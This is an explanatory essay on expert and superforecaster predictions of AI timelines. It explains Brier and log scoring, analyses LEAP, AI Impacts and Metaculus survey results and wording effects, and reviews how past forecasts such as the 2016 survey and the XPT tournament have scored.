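# Expert forecasts of AI timelines, and how far to trust confident predictions outside the forecaster's field

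## Who forecasts AI, and how a forecast is scored

Forecasts about AI fall into two broad kinds. A timeline forecast gives a probability, or a median date, for when AI will reach a stated level of capability, such as doing every task a human worker can do. Other forecasts concern what will happen to jobs, economic growth, governments or human survival as AI approaches that level. AI researchers, company leaders, economists and practised forecasters publish both kinds, and one person often gives both in the same essay or interview. Both are stated as dates or percentages, but they depend on different knowledge, and someone can know a lot about one and little about the other.

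Dario Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and has worked with AI systems for over a decade. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "powerful AI" could be as little as one to two years away, although it could also be considerably further out. He defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields that can work alone for days or weeks and run in millions of copies. He bases his forecast partly on scaling laws, the observation that AI systems get predictably better as developers add computing power and training tasks, which he and his co-founders were among the first to track. He also draws on what he can see of the models being developed for the next few months.

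In the same essay, Amodei forecast that AI "will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1–5 years", a line quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Eight months earlier, he had made a starker forecast, telling Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of those jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. No scaling law yields these figures. The number of junior lawyers a firm dismisses once software can draft its contracts, for example, depends on what clients will pay for, what regulators allow, and whether the partners would rather cut costs or take on more work.

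By May 2026 Amodei was giving a different account of how AI would affect jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reported that he now invoked the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century British economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. By the same logic, cheaper legal services may raise demand so much that there is work for more lawyers. Amodei credited recent arguments by the economists Alex Imas and Torsten Slok, but added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, which could strain the economy in unfamiliar ways. Lichtenberg leaves open whether new evidence changed his mind or his warnings of a bloodbath had become politically damaging. Either way, the new argument came from economics and has nothing to do with how fast models improve.

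A more recent case comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. At roughly that point, a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. They reached the date by extrapolating, in several ways, how much AI already speeds up AI research. A paragraph later, they state that China will probably be able to steal the training recipe if a company trains such a system soon. That may well be right, but the research-speed extrapolations don't support it. Checking it would take someone who knows how AI companies guard their secrets and what Chinese intelligence services can do.

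### The groups who forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute has run a survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly rounds of questions to experts, the general public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* lists the experts as AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists.

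Surveys have reached more machine-learning researchers than any other group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers collected in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published in top AI venues. Such researchers know first-hand which methods work, which problems remain unsolved, and how quickly research has moved, though each knows the pace only in their own area. Asked whether progress in their area had been faster in the first or the second half of their time in it, 60% chose the second half and 17% the first.

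Staff of AI companies see models before the public does and know what their employers plan to train next. They also tend to own shares in those companies, and people who expect advanced AI soon are more likely to take such jobs. In the investment newsletter *How fast is AI going to develop?*, Klement suspects a "talking your own book" effect when AI experts predict more economic growth from AI than other groups do.

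AI policy researchers study laws, agencies and negotiations between states, and most of them rely on others for the technical outlook. Economists know how earlier technologies spread and how they affected wages and demand, but they have no special insight into what next year's models will be able to do. A March 2026 study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, avoided this problem by defining slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 in terms of concrete capabilities. An economist could then say what would follow from rapid progress without being able to judge whether it is coming. Swedroe, in *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, points out that this design separates three questions people often treat as one: how fast capabilities will advance, what the economy will do, and what governments should do about it.

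Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers have selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, which mostly covered politics and economics over fairly short periods. They have practice turning scattered evidence into probabilities, and their scores measure how well they did it, but few of them have firsthand experience with machine learning.

Labels can hide these differences. According to Klement, the March 2026 study questioned 401 members of the public, 69 economists, 38 superforecasters, 27 people from the AI industry and 25 who work on AI policy, then merged the last two groups into one category of "AI experts". Nearly half of those "AI experts" therefore work on policy. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues counted someone as an expert if they had postgraduate education in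 a relevant discipline and saw the topic as central to their professional identity. They concede that this is crude and would have preferred something like medical licensing exams. The definition is hard to apply to a question about AI and unemployment, because it is unclear which disciplines are relevant.

### Building AI systems and forecasting them

Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", who might lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect how AI develops. The earlier preprint of the paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reports signs that these researchers are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions in the survey. Their answers can shift by decades with the wording of a question. The preprint still places them among the people best able to make an educated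 guess.

Researchers' daily work partly explains this. Their experiments quickly show whether a particular method works, but give them almost no feedback on a guess about where the whole field will be in ten years. Nobody scores that guess, and by the time the outcome is known, most people have forgotten what they said.

Amodei makes a case for trusting the judgement of people who build AI systems. He thinks people who do not build them every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how easily a clean-sounding story turns out wrong and how hard it is to predict an AI system's behaviour from first principles. This is a fair criticism of theorising without practical experience, but it does less to show that builders forecast well. Builders mainly learn from that experience that predictions in this area fail, which applies to their own predictions too.

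One person can have both subject knowledge and forecasting skill. Lennart Heim, the subject of RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, researched the computing resources behind advanced AI and also ranks among the "Pro Forecasters" of a public forecasting platform. He went to a calibration workshop to learn forecasting. RAND interviewed him because it wanted to recruit and train forecasters among its own researchers, which suggests that forecasting skill doesn't come automatically with subject knowledge.

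No group has a track record of predicting when AI will reach human level across the board, because that has not happened yet. Repeated surveys offer a partial substitute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that surveying the same panel repeatedly, as LEAP does, may help distinguish real changes of view from noise and identify the experts who respond best to new evidence.

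### Three attitudes to the numbers

Some people defer to AI specialists. They argue that the people who train these systems have watched measured abilities keep climbing while public opinion swung between excitement and talk of a "wall". Individual breakthroughs are hard to predict, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) observes that long-run progress has been impressively regular in many technical fields, including computer hardware and solar energy, and they think specialists are well placed to spot such regularities in AI. Recent experience encourages them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and judged that AI experts had come closer than superforecasters, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. People who defer to specialists see no reason to prefer the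 guess of an outsider who learned about the technology from the specialists' own papers.

Others prefer forecasters whose past predictions have been checked. They argue that knowing a subject and predicting it are separate abilities, and that only scored forecasts can establish the second. In Philip Tetlock's long-running study of political judgement, specialists struggled to beat people from other fields. Specialists also have a professional interest in the importance of their subject. Tetlock and colleagues warn readers to expect experts on nuclear proliferation to see a high risk of it, and AI researchers have the same reason to think that AI will change everything. By contrast, a superforecaster's standing depends on being right, whatever the answer. Superforecasters sometimes give earlier dates than experts. For software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, the Forecasting Research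 Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median of 2028 for superforecasters and 2030 for experts.

A third camp distrusts all such numbers. A weather forecaster can base a 30% chance of rain on thousands of similar days, but someone who gives a 10% chance of human extinction through AI has no similar cases to draw on. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call presenting a hunch as a measurement "pseudo-quantification" in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and they conclude that governments should not base policy on such figures. They discuss only the probability of existential catastrophe, but the same concern applies to any long-range forecast about human affairs. Tetlock and colleagues describe "Radical Skeptics", who hold that small chance events compound over the years until prediction becomes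 futile, and "Moderate Meliorists", who expect some topics to remain predictable for much longer than others and want to find out which.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys of AI researchers, responds to distrust of these forecasts in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argues that deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology already involves a guess about its benefits and harms, and that the open guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of the official who has to decide. Her argument is a reason to collect forecasts, but she does not claim that the survey forecasts are reliable.

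### Keeping score

A forecast can be scored only if its question is clear. Tetlock and colleagues check this with a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. Amodei's "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" would fail, because the clairvoyant would have to ask which fields count and how many make "most". The question of whether unemployment in the United States will reach at least 10% by May 2030 would pass.

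The next thing to know is the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen. A base rate always belongs to a period of time. If an event has probability f each year, and the years are independent, then the probability of at least one such event in T years is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which compounds to 63.4% over a century. People who add the yearly chances get 100% instead, and people who average them get 1%. Forecasters of human-level AI face an earlier problem, because they must first agree on which past events are of the same kind.

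Good forecasts have both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 80% of the events a forecaster gives an 80% chance should occur. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. It is impressive only when the questions are fairly difficult. Tetlock and colleagues note, for example, that it was easy to see that Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to become a nuclear power.

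Each of the two usual scores reflects both qualities. Let p be the stated probability, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Brier score = (p − o)²

Log score = −ln(p) if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log score, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions. Someone who gives 90% to an event gets a Brier score of 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. The corresponding log scores are 0.105 and 2.30. If the forecast is 99% and the event does not happen, the Brier score rises only modestly, to 0.98, but the log score doubles to 4.61. For a 100% forecast that turns out wrong, the Brier score reaches its maximum of 1, while the log score is infinite.

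In an invented example, three people forecast 100 events, of which 20 happen. Anna knows only the base rate, so she gives every event a 20% chance. Ben gives an 80% chance to 20 of the events, of which 16 happen, and a 5% chance to the other 80, of which 4 happen. Carla sorts the events into the same two groups as Ben but gives the first group a 99% chance and the second 1%.

| Forecaster | Calibration | Discrimination | Average Brier score | Average log score |
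|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (20% for everything) | perfect | none | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| Ben (80% or 5%) | perfect | good | 0.070 | 0.259 |
| Carla (99% or 1%) | overconfident | same as Ben's | 0.079 | 0.378 |

Carla's overconfidence makes her about 12% worse than Ben on the Brier score and about 46% worse on the log score, but she still beats Anna on both. An overconfident specialist can therefore score better than a perfectly calibrated person who knows only the base rate. It is often sensible to keep such a specialist's ranking of the events but make her probabilities less extreme.

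Under both scores, forecasters get their best expected result by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes 70% and says 70% can expect a Brier score of 0.21, while one who believes 70% but says 100% can expect a worse 0.30. Television interviews and fundraising aren't scored this way, so a forecaster may benefit there from claiming 100%.

Less than three months before Lifland and colleagues published their November post, the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's models gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. They now think this has happened, based on their reading of estimates by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. If they are right, even a 4% forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.92 and a log score of 3.22, both very poor. But events with a true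 probability of 4% happen one time in 25, so only a longer run of forecasts can distinguish a bad model from bad luck.

Timeline forecasts are also hard to score from a single date. A median date of 2030 means a 50% chance by the end of that year, and a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Useful scoring takes probabilities for several years, so it helps that Grace and colleagues requested three pairs of years and probabilities for each milestone. "Could be as little as 1–2 years away" gives no probability, and neither does the 2025 warning that AI "could" raise unemployment to 10–20%. For now, the practical way to score forecasters of advanced AI is to use nearer and narrower milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* made this point in 2017. Its respondents expected many of the listed milestones within a decade, so the years since have been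 able to show which individuals were worth listening to.

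## What current timeline surveys say, and how wording moves the answer

In the eighth wave of LEAP, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist. People use the term for very different machines, so the institute defined it. The system must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. It must also outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It does not need to do physical work. Software that outperformed nine in ten lawyers and accountants but fell short of good air traffic controllers would not count.

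The institute asked panelists how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. It separately asked what year they expect this, assuming it happens at all. The median expert answered 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

"Experts expect AGI by 2050" is a misleading summary of these answers. The 2050 date is a conditional forecast, and it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree before 2100. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 puts that chance back in:

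| By the end of | Chance, assuming agreement before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | about 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | about 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | about 60% |

For even odds overall, the conditional probability has to reach 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so linear interpolation gives a date of about 2057.

This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from two separate answers, and the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median year. Suppose three experts give AGI a 95%, 80% and 40% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does arrive by then, they give a 90%, 20% and 50% chance, respectively, that it arrives by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' overall chances for 2050 are 86%, 16% and 20%, with a median of 20%. Nobody can tell how far LEAP's true figure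 is from 40% without the individual answers.

Forecasters are also predicting when panelists will agree that a system meets the standard, which may be later than the technology arrives. They could argue for years about whether it does so in every occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents the panel as a three-year project, so a vote in 2050 is mainly a way to give the question a clear answer. The institute's summary is also inconsistent about the target. A footnote describes AGI as a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile but does not require success in every occupation.

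### The same panel on nearer targets

The panel's experts gave a median date of 2030 for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, two decades before their conditional date for AGI. The general public's median for the same tasks was 2037. Software tasks with a checkable result are a small part of what lawyers, managers and teachers do, so a gap is reasonable, but we can't tell from the survey whether it should be 20 years.

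The panel's answers about software do not fit together very well either. At the start of the survey, the best AI system managed 80% success on tasks of about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert said 2030. Experts may expect progress to slow, or many of them may have answered one question without checking it against the other. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

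In the same wave, panelists also forecast AI's overall impact by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Electricity is a "technology of the century" (level 8), agriculture a "technology of the millennium" (level 9) and the rise of humans a "technology of the epoch" (level 10). Experts on average gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The last two add up to a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, compared with only about a 20% chance that the panel will agree by 2039 that AGI exists. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one is an average and the other comes from medians. Still, they suggest that many experts think AI could transform society before it meets LEAP's definition of AGI, which a forecast of the AGI date alone would not show.

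The Forecasting Research Institute had also asked the impact question nine months earlier, so the two sets of answers show how forecasts changed. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. The public's forecasts barely changed. Individually, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. The institute's next two waves covered other subjects. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic backsliding, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers possible benefits.

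### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, which runs the surveys of machine-learning researchers, uses a more demanding target than LEAP. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can do every task, including fixing a sink, better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents must assume that science continues without major disruption.

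The newest results are in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, so they can't reflect anything AI companies released in the 21 months between. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the combined answers give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042. In 2016 that date was 2061. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, with the largest drop between 2022 and 2023.

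AI Impacts has also asked about "full automation of labour", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. These dates are far later:

| Survey year | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Because occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation better and more cheaply, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. The question is also about what machines could do, so slow adoption by employers or resistance from trade unions should make no difference. Yet the 2024 survey puts full automation 56 years after HLMI, down from more than a century in 2022.

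AI Impacts randomly assigns the two questions to different people, so the gap doesn't require any individual to contradict themselves. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, but suspect that definitions and wording account for part of it. One plausible cause is that people who get the occupation version first consider several particular jobs, such as surgeon, and name one they think will be among the last automated, so they have a difficult case in mind when they date full automation. People who get the task version have only an abstract phrase, and may not picture the hardest tasks. If that is right, the 2042 date is probably earlier than respondents would believe after thinking it through, but this doesn't make 2098 correct, because dwelling on one difficult job could push people too far in the other direction.

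Secondhand accounts can hide the contradiction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports the 69-year gap from 2023, but describes HLMI as the ability to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This makes the two milestones AI Impacts asked about sound much less alike than they were. A gap of decades would be easy to understand if one milestone meant doing most professions at a typical level and the other meant doing all of them at a superior level.

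The survey also varies what respondents fill in. Some get a fixed number of years, such as 10 or 20, and state the chance of HLMI within that time. Others get fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and state a year for each. Someone with settled beliefs would give consistent answers either way, but people who get fixed years tend to imply later dates. AI Impacts combines both versions so that its headline figure doesn't depend on just one of them.

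### From answers to a headline date

The dates these surveys publish are calculated from respondents' answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that an analyst fits a continuous curve to each person's three pairs of years and probabilities and then combines the curves. Both steps involve judgement. If someone gives a 30% chance for the latest year on offer, the year when their probability reaches 50% depends on the shape of the fitted curve. This matters most for distant targets such as full automation.

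The reported date also depends on how the researchers' answers are combined. Suppose three researchers give HLMI by 2040 a chance of 90%, 40% and 20%. An analyst who averages these gets 50% and would report 2040 as the even-odds date, while one who takes the median gets 40% and would report a later year. One-year differences, such as 2059 versus 2060 for the 2022 survey, are therefore not worth arguing about, and even the five-year move from 2047 to 2042 is small compared with the effects of wording.

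Wording also affects how people read the best-known result of these surveys. AI Impacts asked how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. In 2023 the median answer was 5%. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 presented this as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The question also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control. By the end of 2024 the median had risen to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

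An open-ended question gives a very different impression. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The samples differ, but even the same person could put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still name disinformation as their main concern, because it is already happening.

### How much of the spread comes from the target

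Other forecasters use targets that are easier to reach. The AI Futures Project's "superhuman AI researcher" needs to excel at only one profession. In late July 2026, Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI", based on about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", based on about 1,900. The dates are about four years apart, though a newspaper might call both targets by the same name.

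The loosest definition of AGI comes from a poll by the outlet Cybernews in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes 103 respondents who had published or contributed to AI papers, including preprints. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, including tasks outside its training. Of the respondents, 22.3% think AGI already exists, 24.3% expect it within two years and 19.4% expect it in three to five years, so the median answer is three to five years. Yet 52.4% also think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small to carry much weight, but it shows how a looser definition can shorten forecasts.

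| Who answered | When | Target | Roughly even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | during 2027 ("likely") |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Cybernews respondents | October 2026 | Intellectual tasks at the level of a well-educated person | 2029–2031 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks, 80% success | 2030 |
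| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Every task | 2042 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, with most panelists agreeing | about 2057 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 |

Harder targets mostly get later dates, so a large part of the seventy-year spread comes from differences in the targets rather than disagreement about how fast AI is improving. Someone could consistently accept 2027 for an automated AI researcher and 2042 for machines that do everything. But the target doesn't explain every difference in the table. HLMI covers physical work and has to be cheaper than human labour, while LEAP's AGI only has to do desk work and can cost five times as much. HLMI should therefore take longer, yet it gets the earlier date. LEAP's condition that panelists must agree may delay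 its date somewhat. The rest has to come from who answered, how the institutions asked, and how analysts combined the answers, and no published comparison separates these causes.

### A question about other panelists

An early round of LEAP shows how a small difference in wording can change what a number means. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and completes years of research in days or weeks. The survey asked panelists to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match for reality at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario. The institute's first report and its launch post presented this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario occurring.

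The expected share of a vote differs from the probability of an outcome. Suppose Farah and Goran both answer 23%. Farah is sure that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 23% of panelists will call progress rapid, which leaves no chance that most will. Goran sees a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that every panelist will call it rapid, and otherwise expects none to, which makes the chance of a majority 23%. That chance can be higher still. A panelist who sees an almost 46% chance that barely more than half the panel will choose "rapid", and otherwise expects no votes for it, would also answer 23%.

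Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out the problem in November 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report and the post. In fact, the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to say that the state of AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The institute did not ask for a probability, so nobody can recover one from that figure.

The mistake affects the published probabilities for the three 2030 scenarios and any article that took them from the original version. It does not affect the AGI forecast from 2026. That question also involved other panelists' views, but the institute asked for the probability that more than half of them would agree, so the 80% is a probability. Forecasts of what would follow from rapid progress are also unaffected, because they don't depend on how likely that scenario is.

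### Who is asked, and who answers

For its latest survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Portfolio reports that 2,052 people (about 10%) answered, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The claim that "half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk of catastrophe" therefore refers to about 760 people, half of those who answered that question.

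People who reply to a survey may differ from people who don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. By contrast, Scientific American suggested that the 2023 survey leaned towards an alarmist view. The organisers of that survey compared response rates across groups and found most of them similar. This is reassuring, but they could compare only characteristics they can observe in people who never reply, which don't include views on AGI.

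The 2024 sample probably includes too few staff from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. These staff have seen the newest systems, and their employers' leaders tend to expect fast progress, so having too few of them may make the survey's dates later, though no one knows by how much.

LEAP asks several groups the same questions, so their answers can be compared directly. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of LEAP's forecasts, while the median expert expected much less than the heads of leading AI companies. The choice of whom to count as an expert can therefore change a survey's result even when the questions stay the same.

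Even within the expert group, a median says little about how uncertain the forecast is. If an analyst averages the experts' probability distributions, the variance of the result has two parts:

Total variance = average of each expert's own variance + variance between the experts' central estimates

Suppose one expert expects AGI in 2040 and another in 2060, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. Each expert's variance is 100, and the variance between the two central dates is also 100, so the combined forecast has a variance of 200, or a standard deviation of about 14 years. A chart of only the two central dates would leave out half of that variance. If the experts talked until they both settled on 2050, but neither became any surer, the standard deviation would still be 10 years. Surveying more experts would measure this uncertainty more precisely without reducing it.

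## How past forecasts of AI progress have scored

Nobody can yet score a forecast of human-level AI by 2042 or 2057, but people have published such forecasts for decades, and some of the earlier dates have passed. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 AI timeline predictions. Both experts and non-experts most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Armstrong and Sotala reported that the experts contradicted one another considerably, and that nothing distinguished expert predictions from those of non-experts or from older predictions that had already failed.

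Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 comparison of expert and non-expert predictions was mistaken. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces the mistake to an error in how the pair built and read a spreadsheet, and they agree. Their public dataset doesn't divide people into experts and non-experts. According to AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, the analysis had grouped experts who gave no reasons with non-experts who listened to experts. When AI Impacts plotted AI researchers, AGI researchers, futurists and other people separately, their predictions looked fairly different. This doesn't show that the researchers are more accurate, but the study no longer supports the often-repeated claim that experts are no better than anyone else at predicting AI.

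AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the same collection, shows that people who make public statements predict earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. AGI researchers also appear more optimistic than other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* suggests these differences arise because people who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a prediction, and because optimists are more likely to enter the field. A list of failed predictions from books and interviews therefore mostly shows how enthusiasts did, and may reveal little about ordinary researchers. The data do not support the popular suspicion that people time their predictions so that AI arrives within their own lifetimes. If they did, older people should predict a shorter wait, but the correlation between age and predicted wait is −0.017.

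### The 2016 survey after five and a half years

A survey avoids the publication problem because researchers with unremarkable opinions get the same questions as everyone else. In 2016, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when 32 narrow tasks, such as writing a top-forty song, would become feasible. For each task, they estimated how many years it would take to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked the median answers after six and a half years. Under the survey's definition, a task was feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year, so he scored the forecasts for only the first five and a half years.

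He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.19. Giving every milestone a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, which is easy to beat. Someone who knew that 10 of the 32 would happen, but not which ones, could have given each a 31% chance and scored 0.215. The researchers did only slightly better than that, though they didn't have the benefit of hindsight.

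Levermore also tested how the score would have changed if the researchers had answered differently:

| Change to the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.19 |
| Every milestone takes 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| Every milestone comes 1.2 times sooner | 0.21 |
| Every date shifts by a factor of 1.5, either way | 0.26–0.27 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the milestones | 0.31 |

The last row is the most informative because shuffling keeps the overall pace and changes only the order. The jump to 0.31 therefore suggests that the researchers knew something about which tasks would come first. Still, text generation and coding advanced faster than they expected, and game playing and robotics advanced more slowly.

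These scores are rough, and the true score of the forecasts could be somewhat better or worse than 0.19. Levermore had to judge whether each milestone had happened, and his 90% confidence interval for the number that had ran from 7 to 15. He could count only public achievements. He also rounded most probabilities down instead of fitting a curve. For example, if respondents gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he scored them as if they had said 10% at five and a half years.

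He also scored only one of the survey's two wordings. Respondents asked to name a year gave AI a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song within ten years, while those asked for the probability within ten years gave 27.5%. If AI writes the song in time, the first answer gets a Brier score of 0.25 and the second gets a worse score of 0.53. If it doesn't, the first still gets 0.25 and the second gets 0.08, which is much better. Both groups were AI researchers, so the profession's score depends on which wording is used.

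A lower Brier score shows better forecasting only if both groups answered the same questions. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes a tournament that Metaculus and the AI Index ran from December 2018 to December 2019, with 100 questions and 2,700 predictions. On the questions resolved by 2020, the community's average Brier score was 0.146. But on a list where only one event in ten happens, a person who says 10% every time will score 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual events.

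### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts, according to Hadshar, writing with the institute. They answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with dates ranging from 2024 to 2100.

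*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone debated again and revised their forecasts. The institute promised prizes for accuracy on the questions for 2024 and 2030. Because it could not do the same for 2100, it also paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other participants' forecasts well.

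Participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They had already seen GPT-3 and the first good image generators. One team reported that its members disagreed mainly about whether to extrapolate from such recent models or heed the roughly 75-year history of overoptimistic predictions about AI.

The experts were not a random sample of their professions. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cite figures from the full report showing that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts who agreed to spend months debating human extinction may also differ from colleagues who declined.

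By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had assigned to four AI results. Three were scores on standard language-model tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

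| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected less progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. A benchmark can end at any score, so even an excellent forecaster gives only a modest probability to a result at least as high as the actual one. Over many unrelated questions, a calibrated forecaster's probabilities would average 50%. The superforecasters' probabilities for the three benchmarks average about 12%, which is poor by that standard, although three benchmarks are too few to say how poor.

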